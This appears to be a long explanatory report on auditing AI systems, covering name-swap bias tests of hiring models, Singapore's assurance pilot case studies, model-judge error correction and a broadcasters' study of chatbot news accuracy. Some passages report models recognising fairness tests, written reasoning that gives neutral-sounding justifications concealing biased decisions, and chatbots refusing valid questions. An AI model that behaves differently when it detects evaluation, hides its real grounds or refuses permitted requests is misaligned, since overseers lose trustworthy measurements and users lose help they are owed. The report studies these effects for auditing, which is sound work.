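Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. A recruiter can use one to search résumés, with the job description as the query. The researchers took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put different names on each résumé, using 20 first names for each combination of race and sex, and always the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. They selected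 the 10 per cent of résumés most similar to each job description. For each occupation and each of three models, they tested whether the groups' shares of the selected résumés differed by more than chance would explain.

| Names compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
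| Black female and Black male | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White male and Black male | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White and Black, equally common names | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants, so they show how consistent the bias was but not how large. The researchers first used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to mirror the American population. When they switched to equally common names, the models favoured Black names more often than white ones (last row). An auditor could defend using either set, even though they lead to opposite conclusions. The first is closer to a real pool of applicants, while the second does more to separate race from the rarity of a name.

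### Choices in the design

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names also suggest education, income and citizenship. If an auditor uses only a few names, a model's reaction to one of them can look like a reaction to a whole group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) therefore uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, and gives the men and women of each racial group the same surname.

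A third version of the résumé, with no name, helps to interpret a gap between the other two versions' scores. Suppose a model gives the man's version 70 points and the woman's 66. If the nameless version also scores 66, the model is adding points for the man's name, not deducting them for the woman's. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) made this comparison and found that some models marked named résumés down while others marked them up.

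Applications without names can still signal an applicant's race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a college alumni group to anonymous résumés. Some listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. This alone produced biased decisions, although the colleges may also differ in prestige.

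The text around a résumé in the prompt can affect a model's decision more than the candidate's name does. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, and in a plain test four models showed minimal bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications for these decisions, so reading it would not have exposed the bias. Adjusting the models' internal activations reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, but an outside auditor with black-box access cannot do that.

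When a model compares several candidates at once, auditors should put each group in each position equally often, because the order can also affect the model's choice. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one the model chose. The study also compared six answer formats and found that numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. Auditors need to check whether a model's answers reflect qualifications, because a model that gave every applicant 7 out of 10 would pass any test that changes only the applicants' names.

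Sampling temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each next word. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely word, and many researchers use this setting to make their results repeatable. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Zero is also the wrong setting if the employer uses a higher one, and the auditor then has to repeat each prompt to measure how much the answers vary. But a hundred repeats of one prompt test only one résumé and one name, so once the auditor has measured the variation, it is usually better to spend the remaining budget on more résumés.

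### Newer models and conflicting results

Gao and colleagues gave the same test to fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates with distinctively Black and white names for real entry-level jobs. It answered only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. A similar test compared men's and women's names. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points. A positive number favours white or male names.

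| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of models tested, the race and gender gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini could be due to chance, as could the smaller of Gemma 4's two gaps. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white or male names. The largest gap favouring Black names was 3.01 points, in a small Llama model, and the largest favouring women's names was 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers reversed the bias when they later trained their models to behave acceptably. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the study did not test it and included only one model from 2023.

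Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models that were current in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loans and emergency triage. They fixed their main test before collecting any data. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Black names still received ratings about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The models ranked candidates listed first 0.11 places higher on average. This effect was about twice the largest difference between groups, although the study did not establish that it was reliably larger.

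Roy, Majumdar and Deb also found little or no bias in any of their four models, either with names that signal race or with Indian surnames that signal caste. In November 2026, however, Keita and colleagues found a consistent gap in favour of men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and used five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was 1 to 3 per cent higher for the men's versions.

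Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers tested. Bloomberg's models were from the generation in which Gao and colleagues still found a bias towards white names, so the two results are compatible. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models measure similarity between texts, and training a chatbot to answer politely and fairly may have no effect on such a model. Keita and colleagues changed the wording as well as the names, using words such as "empathetic" in the women's versions and "decisive" in the men's. In a smaller experiment with identical wording, the name, title and pronouns alone raised the man's estimated salary in three of four models that acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four that acted as senior experts. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

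Pooling results across models can also hide a gap in one of them. Gao and colleagues found that one large Qwen3.5 model favoured Black names by about 1 point, and Vohra and Ravikiran included the same model in their panel of five. If the other four had no bias, the panel's average gap would be only about 0.2 points.

Models may also appear fair because they detect the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for. It called the request a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. The models gave all four candidates the same rank every time. The researchers then made a disguised version in which the applications also differed in quality. The models volunteered that description only 2 per cent of the time, and the hiring rankings still showed no detectable racial gap. This makes it less likely that test detection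 was masking a bias, at least one that names alone would trigger.

Some published gaps may be mistakes. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks, new wording seemed to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points, but the two racial groups had received different applications in that part of the test. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

The evidence for small or vanishing gaps is strongest for short, plain prompts. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when prompts included realistic company details, which Vohra and Ravikiran's minimal prompts left out. An employer whose product adds several pages of instructions to each résumé cannot rely on a good result from a plain test.

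### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a model selects 10 per cent of applicants with one group's names and 8 per cent with another's. The impact ratio is 0.80, exactly on the four-fifths line. An auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each group's names appear on different résumés, the standard formula gives the number of prompts per group:

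n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. The auditor needs about 6,400 prompts in all. Most of the variation in the answers comes from the résumés, since some applicants are much better qualified than others.

A paired test removes that variation by using the same résumé for both names. In this invented example, the model receives the same 1,000 résumés under each name.

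| | Selected with name B | Rejected with name B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with name A | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Rejected with name A | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The name changed the decision for only 40 résumés, or 4 per cent. The other 960 contribute nothing to the gap. If d is the share of résumés for which the decision changes, the required number of pairs is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

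n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0400 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 ≈ 780

That makes 1,560 prompts, about a quarter of the earlier total. The size of the reduction depends on how consistently the model treats two versions of the same résumé. If its decisions on the two versions were unrelated, they would differ for 16.4 per cent of résumés, and the formula would again give about 3,200. In the racial test by Gao and colleagues, the share of changed decisions ranged from 2.3 to 15.2 per cent among models released after 2023. An auditor can estimate this share with a small pilot before setting the sample size.

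Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether the changed decisions split evenly between the two names. GPT-3.5 Turbo's decision changed for 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. If race had no effect, each name would be favoured in about 698 pairs, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 37.

Detecting a smaller gap of 0.6 points requires about 8,700 pairs if the share of changed decisions stays at 4 per cent. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so an auditor cannot reach 780 pairs by sending 10 résumés 78 times each. Each job or racial group tested separately needs its own sample.

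### Choosing the most informative queries

An auditor who pays for each query can save money by choosing queries in sequence. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for a different measure of fairness, the gap between two groups' AUROC. This gap is the difference between how well a model ranks real women and how well it ranks real men, so the auditor needs texts labelled with the correct answer and each person's group.

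The auditor first sends the model a small, balanced sample and records its scores. A program then trains two small stand-in models that must roughly match those scores, pushing one towards the largest possible gap between the groups and the other towards the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two gaps. Next, the auditor queries the real model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, because those answers will rule out the most possibilities. The process continues until the range is narrow enough.

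Hartmann and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1 mini, which was used to predict people's occupations from about 50,000 short biographies. Their method needed 340 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while a balanced random sample needed 1,748. In another test, they planted a large bias in a model that detects hateful comments. There, their method needed 144 queries and the random sample needed 5,956.

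The reduction in queries is much smaller when the auditor needs less precision. On the biographies, the method needed 148 queries instead of 212 to estimate the gap to within 0.05, and it did worse than random sampling over the first 100 or so. The actual gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could still hide much of it. Repeatedly training the stand-ins also takes considerable computing power, which is a problem for the small independent auditors the researchers hope to help. A model's owner might also change its answers to conceal a disparity. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) addresses this case with a version of active auditing that tolerates some false answers.

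### When the arithmetic changes the result

Results can also vary with the computer that runs the model, because different chips and software round numbers differently. Companies often run language models with heavily rounded numbers to save time and memory. Zhang and Chu measured how much rounding affects fairness audits in *Same Model, Different People* (November 2026). They kept the model, records, cut-off and audit code the same and changed the numerical settings. Their tasks involved income, employment status, mortgages and hospital readmission, not résumés.

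A small language model using careful 32-bit arithmetic made the same 204,204 decisions on three kinds of chip as it did with more precise arithmetic. A faster setting called TF32, which rounds numbers to about three significant digits before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one NVIDIA chip and 39 on another, affecting partly different people. All the changed decisions were close to the cut-off, and none altered the result of an audit under the tests the researchers had planned.

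Eight-bit numbers, which many companies use to run models cheaply, had a larger effect, changing up to 4.1 per cent of the small model's decisions on a task. In a larger model's test on employment status, they raised the share of people selected from 45 to 54 per cent and narrowed the gap between men's and women's selection rates from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The study's limit was 5 points, so the switch to eight-bit numbers took the larger model from failing the audit to passing it.

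Eight-bit arithmetic mainly raised scores overall rather than making the model fairer. When the researchers moved the cut-off so that both settings selected the same number of people, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again. No setting in the study changed a result under the four-fifths rule, and at the original cut-offs every pass or fail that changed was already within the margin of sampling error. Numerical settings are therefore a serious threat mainly when a result is borderline.

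Zhang and Chu want auditors to run the model at least twice under the employer's settings and under a more precise reference, and to report the range of results separately from the sampling error. The report must record:

- the exact model and the numerical precision of its weights and calculations;
- the chip, the software versions and the way the system groups requests into batches;
- the cut-off, the treatment of ties, the groups and the statistical tests.

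For a paired test of a language model, the auditor must record the full prompts, the names, the order of candidates, the temperature, the number of repeats and the dates. Anyone who repeats the audit needs all of this to tell a change in the model from a change in the test. Zhang and Chu concede that their own records do not meet this demanding standard. When a company offers a model only over the internet, an outside auditor currently cannot verify what chips or arithmetic the model uses. The auditor can at least send both versions of each résumé close together and in random order, so that a change of settings halfway through is not mistaken for an effect of the name.

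### Whether invented résumés predict real effects

The main objection to paired tests is that real applicants differ in more than their names. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women more often used words like "cared" and "volunteered" in their résumés, men more often used "repaired" and "competed", and these differences correlated with hiring outcomes. A test that gives both sexes the same text cannot detect whether a model penalises such words. Researchers also rarely have access to commercial hiring products. Wilson and Caliskan's later article, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), argues that a simulation with open models could approximate the effects of these products, but a vendor's prompts, filters and human reviewers may change the result.

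Records of real applications can reveal disparities that no name test would find. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of 4 million applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. About 26 per cent of the applications from Black applicants were for positions where the algorithms had an adverse impact on Black applicants under US employment law standards. The disparity disappeared when the researchers pooled all the positions. Few outsiders get such data, and the algorithms in this study were not language models.

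Supporters can reply that a paired test isolates a single cause. If a model rejects a résumé under one name and accepts it under another, and the pattern holds across hundreds of résumés, the auditor has direct evidence of unequal treatment. Invented résumés are enough to show this if the auditor tests the product the employer uses. The objection is much stronger when the test finds no difference, because a model that ignores names may still react to a college, a career break or a style of writing.

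The range of signals a test varies also limits its use in a legal dispute. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large vendor of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. A test that varied only race and sex would provide no evidence on the age claim.

An employer can give an auditor better material than a public collection of résumés. The auditor can use the employer's own prompts and job advertisements, take past applicants' résumés with identifying details removed, and vary several signals one at a time. If changing the names makes no difference but the groups' real selection rates differ, the auditor knows to examine the content of the résumés and the other stages of hiring next.

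## Language-model applications in Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that used language models with specialist testing firms. The firms had to test whole applications, meaning the model plus its instructions, documents and surrounding software. As the hiring tests showed, a model that looks fair when given a plain prompt can behave differently once an employer adds its own details.

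AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications and 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 participating organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Taiwan, Germany and the United States. The applications included an airport chatbot, a bank's email-writing tool, a coding assistant and a tool for screening job candidates. Twelve served a company's own staff and five served customers or the public. Some participants found their own partners, and the foundation matched the others.

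Each application had to be live or intended for live use, and organisations could not test applications they had built or deployed. The main report does not state who paid the testers. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, because they and the companies they were paired with spent much of their time deciding what to test. Most companies were concerned about inaccurate answers, breaches of their industry's rules, and offensive or harmful content.

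### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads colonoscopy reports and laboratory findings on any tissue removed. It lists the key facts and recommends follow-up under American guidelines, which depend on details such as the number and size of the polyps. If it misses a large polyp, a patient could wait too long for the next examination. The hospital hoped eventually to use the application without a person checking every summary, so it also needed a trustworthy way to score the summaries automatically.

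AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes the test. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised past reports, with the correct answers recorded by medical experts. The reports themselves were the test inputs, so nobody had to invent questions. The hospital changed its prompt slightly so that the application listed eight key facts in a fixed format, and the testing firm, SoftServe, rewrote the guidelines as rules in a computer program. Scripts then checked four things:

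- whether the extracted facts matched the experts' facts;
- whether the recommendation matched the experts' recommendation;
- whether the facts were consistent with each other (a patient with no adenomas, a type of polyp, cannot have a "largest adenoma");
- whether the recommendation followed from the extracted facts under the guidelines.

The scores are confidential, but SoftServe disclosed that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen when several facts lead to the same advice. For example, a guideline might call for an early repeat examination if a patient has many polyps or one large one. An application that misses the large polyp in a patient with many will still give the right advice, but the same error would lead to the wrong advice for a patient with only one large polyp.

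SoftServe also reported that extracting the facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. However, the case study describes the facts extracted one at a time as the reference answers, so the comparison was almost certain to favour that method. The sample was also only 100 summaries, so the true error rate could have been as high as 3 per cent even if all of them had been correct.

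The case study reports no later change to the application. SoftServe suggested rejecting facts that the model extracts with low confidence and showing the source text beside each fact so that a doctor can check it quickly.

### An assistant for money-laundering investigators

The firm Resaro tested FinMate, an assistant made by Tookitaki, which sells anti-money-laundering software to financial institutions. FinMate summarizes each suspicious-activity alert and answers investigators' questions through a chatbot. A wrong amount or name in a summary could lead an investigator to close a case that needed action. An employee could also misuse the chatbot, for example by asking for another customer's personal information.

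Resaro had no real client data, so it created artificial alerts whose facts it knew. Resaro tested 400 summaries, according to AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025). Of these, 200 were in English and covered alerts of different sizes, 100 were in Mandarin, and 100 came from alerts that Resaro had corrupted with spelling mistakes, missing values or impossible numbers such as negative ages. The tester must decide in advance whether a good summary repeats an impossible age, flags it or leaves it out.

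Resaro also generated 300 questions for the chatbot. Its written instructions called for ambiguous requests, occasional typing errors, attempts to obtain forbidden data and varied questions about why an alert had arisen. For the misuse tests, staff collected requests that broke standard anti-money-laundering policies and created variations on them.

To score a summary, Resaro used a language model to extract the facts in the summary and a program to compare them with the known facts. Precision is the share of the stated facts that are correct, and recall is the share of the required facts that appear correctly. If an alert contains 12 important facts and the summary gives 10, of which 9 are correct, precision is 90 per cent and recall is 75 per cent. An auditor needs both measures, because a summary that mentions only one correct transaction has perfect precision, however many others it omits.

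The test checked whether the chatbot refused the misuse requests. A chatbot that refused everything would pass, so auditors should also count refusals of legitimate questions, as the testers of Changi Airport's chatbot did. The FinMate case study gives no scores and reports no changes to the product. Tookitaki spent about 30 hours on the exercise and Resaro about 120.

### Testing the steps inside an application

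Thirteen of the 17 applications used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and passes them to the language model with the user's question. Either the search or the model can cause a wrong answer. Suppose an employee asks how many days of leave staff receive, and the search returns last year's policy. The model may summarize that policy accurately and still give the wrong answer. Rewriting the model's instructions would not help, because the error comes from the search or the document collection.

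IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), based partly on the pilot, recommends two separate tests. The first compares the retrieved passages with those the search should have found. The second checks whether the retrieved passages support each claim in the answer. An application can answer correctly even when its search fails, for instance if the answer was in the model's training data.

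The firm QuantPi tested an investment research assistant made by the company Unique, assessing its document search separately from its final answers. One of the measures in AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Research Assistant* (2025) is mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the first relevant document appears nearer the top of the search results. If that document ranks first for one question, second for another and fourth for a third, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58.

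The firm Verify AI tested an insurer's public road-safety chatbot but could see only its final answers. It found frequent hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, but explaining a failure was slow and uncertain because the testers could not see which passages the chatbot had retrieved. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) also reports that many apparent errors were refusals to answer valid questions. If a chatbot answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, refuses 20 and gets 10 wrong, its accuracy is 70 per cent, but only 10 of its 30 failures could mislead a driver. The insurer would fix the refusals by loosening its safeguards and the wrong answers by improving the search or the model.

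### Checking the documents and the test questions

An application that retrieves documents can be no more reliable than the documents in its collection. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025), a technical team at the Singaporean bank UOB validates each document before adding it to an internal chatbot, and the application rejects files that have the wrong format or contain sensitive information. In another case, a wealth management institution added information about each document's validity so that its staff could check what an answer relied on. An auditor should look for outdated, duplicate and conflicting documents.

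Permissions need a separate test, because a search application may have access to files that the user does not. The auditor can log in as a junior employee and ask a question whose answer appears only in a restricted file. If the application answers correctly, it has leaked the file's contents, even though an accuracy test would count the answer as a success.

Participants in 13 of the 17 tests had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Verify AI divided the insurer's 200-page road safety guide into passages and had a language model write questions from each one. This method takes little effort, and the tester knows which passage contains the answer. But questions written from a passage tend to repeat its wording, so the passage is easier to find than when a driver describes the same problem in everyday language. Verify AI therefore added questions from other documents and from general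 knowledge. IMDA also warns that when documents overlap, a second passage may answer the question equally well, and the test would wrongly count retrieving it as an error.

Test questions may also have appeared in the model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions. LatticeFlow AI, which tested the wealth management institution's research assistant, required test questions to be neither identical to training examples nor too close to them in meaning. Auditors can apply this rule only to training data they can see, and the developers of large models often keep theirs secret. Writing new questions and keeping them private is more practical. Scores are also inflated if staff adjust an application's prompt until it does well on certain examples and then test it on those examples. SoftServe suspected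 something similar at the hospital but did not investigate further.

LatticeFlow AI also found serious flaws in public benchmarks and often had to correct them before use. AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* (2025) explains that, to protect data, LatticeFlow AI excluded the institution's prompts and documents from its own test, used its own test data and concentrated on the underlying model. This is hard to reconcile with the pilot's rule that testers examine the application and not just the model. UOB similarly withheld its exact prompts, and its case study acknowledges that the results are only a proxy for the deployed chatbot's performance.

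### How a model judge scores replies

Human experts are expensive and cannot read thousands of replies after every update. In 13 or 14 of the 17 tests (the main report's table and text differ by one), testers used a model judge to grade the application's output, usually alongside human review.

The judge needs a scoring guide with questions it can answer from the text it is given. To test Standard Chartered's application for drafting emails to wealthy clients, the accounting and consulting firm PwC turned the bank's instructions to the application into a checklist. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes how the judge checked each draft against requirements for completeness, coherence, engagement and compliance, such as the ban on promissory language. The score was the percentage of requirements the draft met. The New Zealand Government's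 *Humanising the machine* describes a similar approach, in which a judge marked the tone and plain language of answers against eight true-or-false statements.

A checklist taken from an application's own instructions shows whether the application follows them, but not whether the bank forgot to include a rule. The percentage of requirements met can also hide a serious fault. An email that meets 19 of 20 requirements scores 95 per cent, even if the one it breaks is the ban on promising a return. An auditor should report requirements this serious separately and fail any draft that breaks one.

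The wording of the guide also matters because, as AI Verify Foundation points out, "faithfulness" can mean either that the source supports a claim or that the source does not contradict it. If a source gives a company's 2024 profit and the reply adds an invented figure for 2023, the reply is faithful only in the second sense. For UOB's chatbot, PwC tested for unsupported and contradicted claims separately. It broke each reply into clauses and searched the source for relevant passages. It counted a clause as a contradiction if it conflicted with a passage, and as a hallucination if the search found no relevant passage. A true statement would therefore count as a hallucination if the search missed the right passage.

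### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

PwC had experts grade a subset of the emails with the same measures and compared their grades with the judge's. Overall agreement is a poor summary when faults are rare. If 5 per cent of replies are faulty, a judge that passes every reply agrees with the experts 95 per cent of the time. An auditor should instead calculate the judge's sensitivity, the share of faulty replies that it flags, and its specificity, the share of good replies that it passes.

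With these two figures, the auditor can correct the observed failure rate:

true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example, experts grade 300 replies, including many with planted faults, and find 100 faulty and 200 good. The judge flags 80 of the faulty replies and 10 of the good ones, so its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.95. It then grades 1,000 new replies and flags 140:

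(0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.75 = 0.12

The estimated failure rate is 12 per cent, not 14. The expected counts show why:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Good | 44 | 836 | 880 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Nearly a third of the flagged replies are good, and the judge misses 24 faulty ones. The correction improves the estimate of the overall rate but does not identify which replies the judge got wrong.

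The correction matters more when an auditor compares two versions. If the developer fixes some faults and the judge then flags 80 replies in 1,000, the flagged share falls from 14 to 8 per cent, a drop of 43 per cent. The corrected failure rate falls by two-thirds, from 12 to 4 per cent, because most of the remaining flags are false alarms.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks because the auditor has only estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity. With that uncertainty included, the first version's failure rate could reasonably be between about 7 and 17 per cent. If the experts had instead graded 300 randomly chosen replies, they could have estimated the rate directly, with a slightly narrower range of about 8 to 16 per cent. The judge therefore saves work mainly when the auditor can reuse it on later versions. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural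 ones, so the auditor may have overestimated the judge's sensitivity.

### Bias in model judges

IMDA warns that language models used as judges may favour longer replies and grade inconsistently when run again. AI Verify Foundation's case study on LatticeFlow AI's test adds that models tend to choose the first answer presented and to favour their own text. PwC also saw a risk in using related models for the application and the judge, but had not observed such a bias in its own tests. None of these sources reports how large the biases are. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring tests measured a related effect, a small advantage for candidates listed first.

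An auditor can look for these biases by reversing the order of two replies, adding harmless padding to one of them, or repeating the grading with a judge from another developer. The last check is especially useful for checking facts, because a judge that makes the same factual errors as the application will miss them.

Bias can also invalidate the correction. In the example above, suppose an update makes the application's replies longer but no more accurate. Because the judge is more lenient towards long replies, its sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60. It now flags 72 of the 120 faulty replies and the same 44 good ones, 116 in all. An auditor who still uses the old sensitivity will calculate a failure rate of 8.8 per cent and wrongly report an improvement. Experts therefore need to grade a new sample after any update that changes the style of the replies.

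Verify AI concluded that a model judge was workable but unreliable without extra safeguards. It compared its judges with human graders, relied on the most consistent ones and used statistical checks on the results. The safeguards mattered because the test included 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 on topics beyond the guide and 50,000 hostile prompts, far too many for people to grade.

### After the pilot

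IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the test results, because they wanted to learn how companies chose and ran their tests. The pilot therefore cannot show how many applications performed badly. It also cannot show whether testing reduced harm, because it did not follow users afterwards. To learn that, the hospital in the colonoscopy case would have to count wrong follow-up dates in real use before and after a change prompted by the tests, or compare clinics that adopted the change with clinics that did not.

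The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025) reports that it extended the work to agentic AI and to risks such as data leaks and prompt injection. Under the terms in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, deployers and testers now choose each other through commercial discussions and have three months to finish the tests and a case study, which the organisers publish. Taking part does not bring regulatory approval. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes a group of 13 pairs, one of which, the recruitment site Jobstreet and the tester AIDX, examined a system for matching people to jobs. The published cases are unlikely to be typical, because the programme offers participants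 publicity and companies whose applications do badly have little reason to seek it.

IMDA released version 1.0 of its Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines, in January 2026. It covers inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. It also includes the case of GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises Singaporean court judgments. As a result of testing, its developers added highlighting for weakly supported paragraphs and for names that do not appear in the source.

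The Starter Kit tells organisations to set a pass mark before testing, so that they cannot lower it to fit a disappointing result. Its example is Litmus, a government testing service with 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95 per cent safe replies. An application could reach that mark with 80 unsafe replies, but even one failure on the most serious topics requires investigation.

The advice on sample size is less reliable. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, but an application that passes all 50 could still fail almost 6 per cent of the time. For rare faults, the Starter Kit repeats a claim from a guest article in the pilot's main report that about 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a 0.01 per cent failure rate with 99.99 per cent confidence. If the prompts are independent, the correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure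 is 63 per cent.

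## Chatbots that answer questions about news and voting

The companies in Singapore's pilot could keep their test scores confidential, but the makers of public chatbots have less control over what gets published, because anyone can ask ChatGPT a question and post the reply. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10 per cent of people used chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Public broadcasters have audited chatbots' answers about news, and an American nonprofit has audited what they tell voters.

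### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran its study with the BBC in 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) says the questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not chosen to trap the assistants. Staff used the free versions with default settings, started a new chat for each question, and asked the assistant to use their broadcaster's reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the block.

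Journalists then graded 2,709 replies without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked five things:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes;
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited source supports the claim;
- whether the reply separates opinion from fact;
- editorialisation, meaning a point of view that the assistant added to its source;
- whether a non-expert gets enough context.

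An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. Staff at each broadcaster reviewed every significant problem the journalists had recorded.

Overall, 45 per cent of replies had at least one significant problem, and 81 per cent had a problem of some kind.

| Assistant | Replies graded | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% |
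| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure, which would be about 34 per cent without it. It also combines false statements with missing or wrong links. Only 20 per cent of replies had a significant accuracy problem, which is a better measure of how often the assistants got the facts wrong. Some replies failed in several ways. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

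The result also depends on the questions. 48 per cent of replies to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of replies to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could easily have changed the overall figure by several percentage points.

The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because they compete with the assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one product, but they could still be too strict with all four. The staff review tended to correct any excess strictness, because it concentrated on the problems journalists had flagged and so was better at removing mistaken criticisms than at finding faults they had missed.

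Among the replies that the BBC graded, the share with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in an earlier BBC study to 37 per cent in the 2025 international round. The assistants may well have improved, but the questions had changed too. The broadcasters had to agree on the 2025 questions further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. No later international round seems to have appeared, and the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026. Those figures were already becoming dated when they were published, because OpenAI had by then replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the free ChatGPT in the test, with GPT-5.

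### The 2026 voting test

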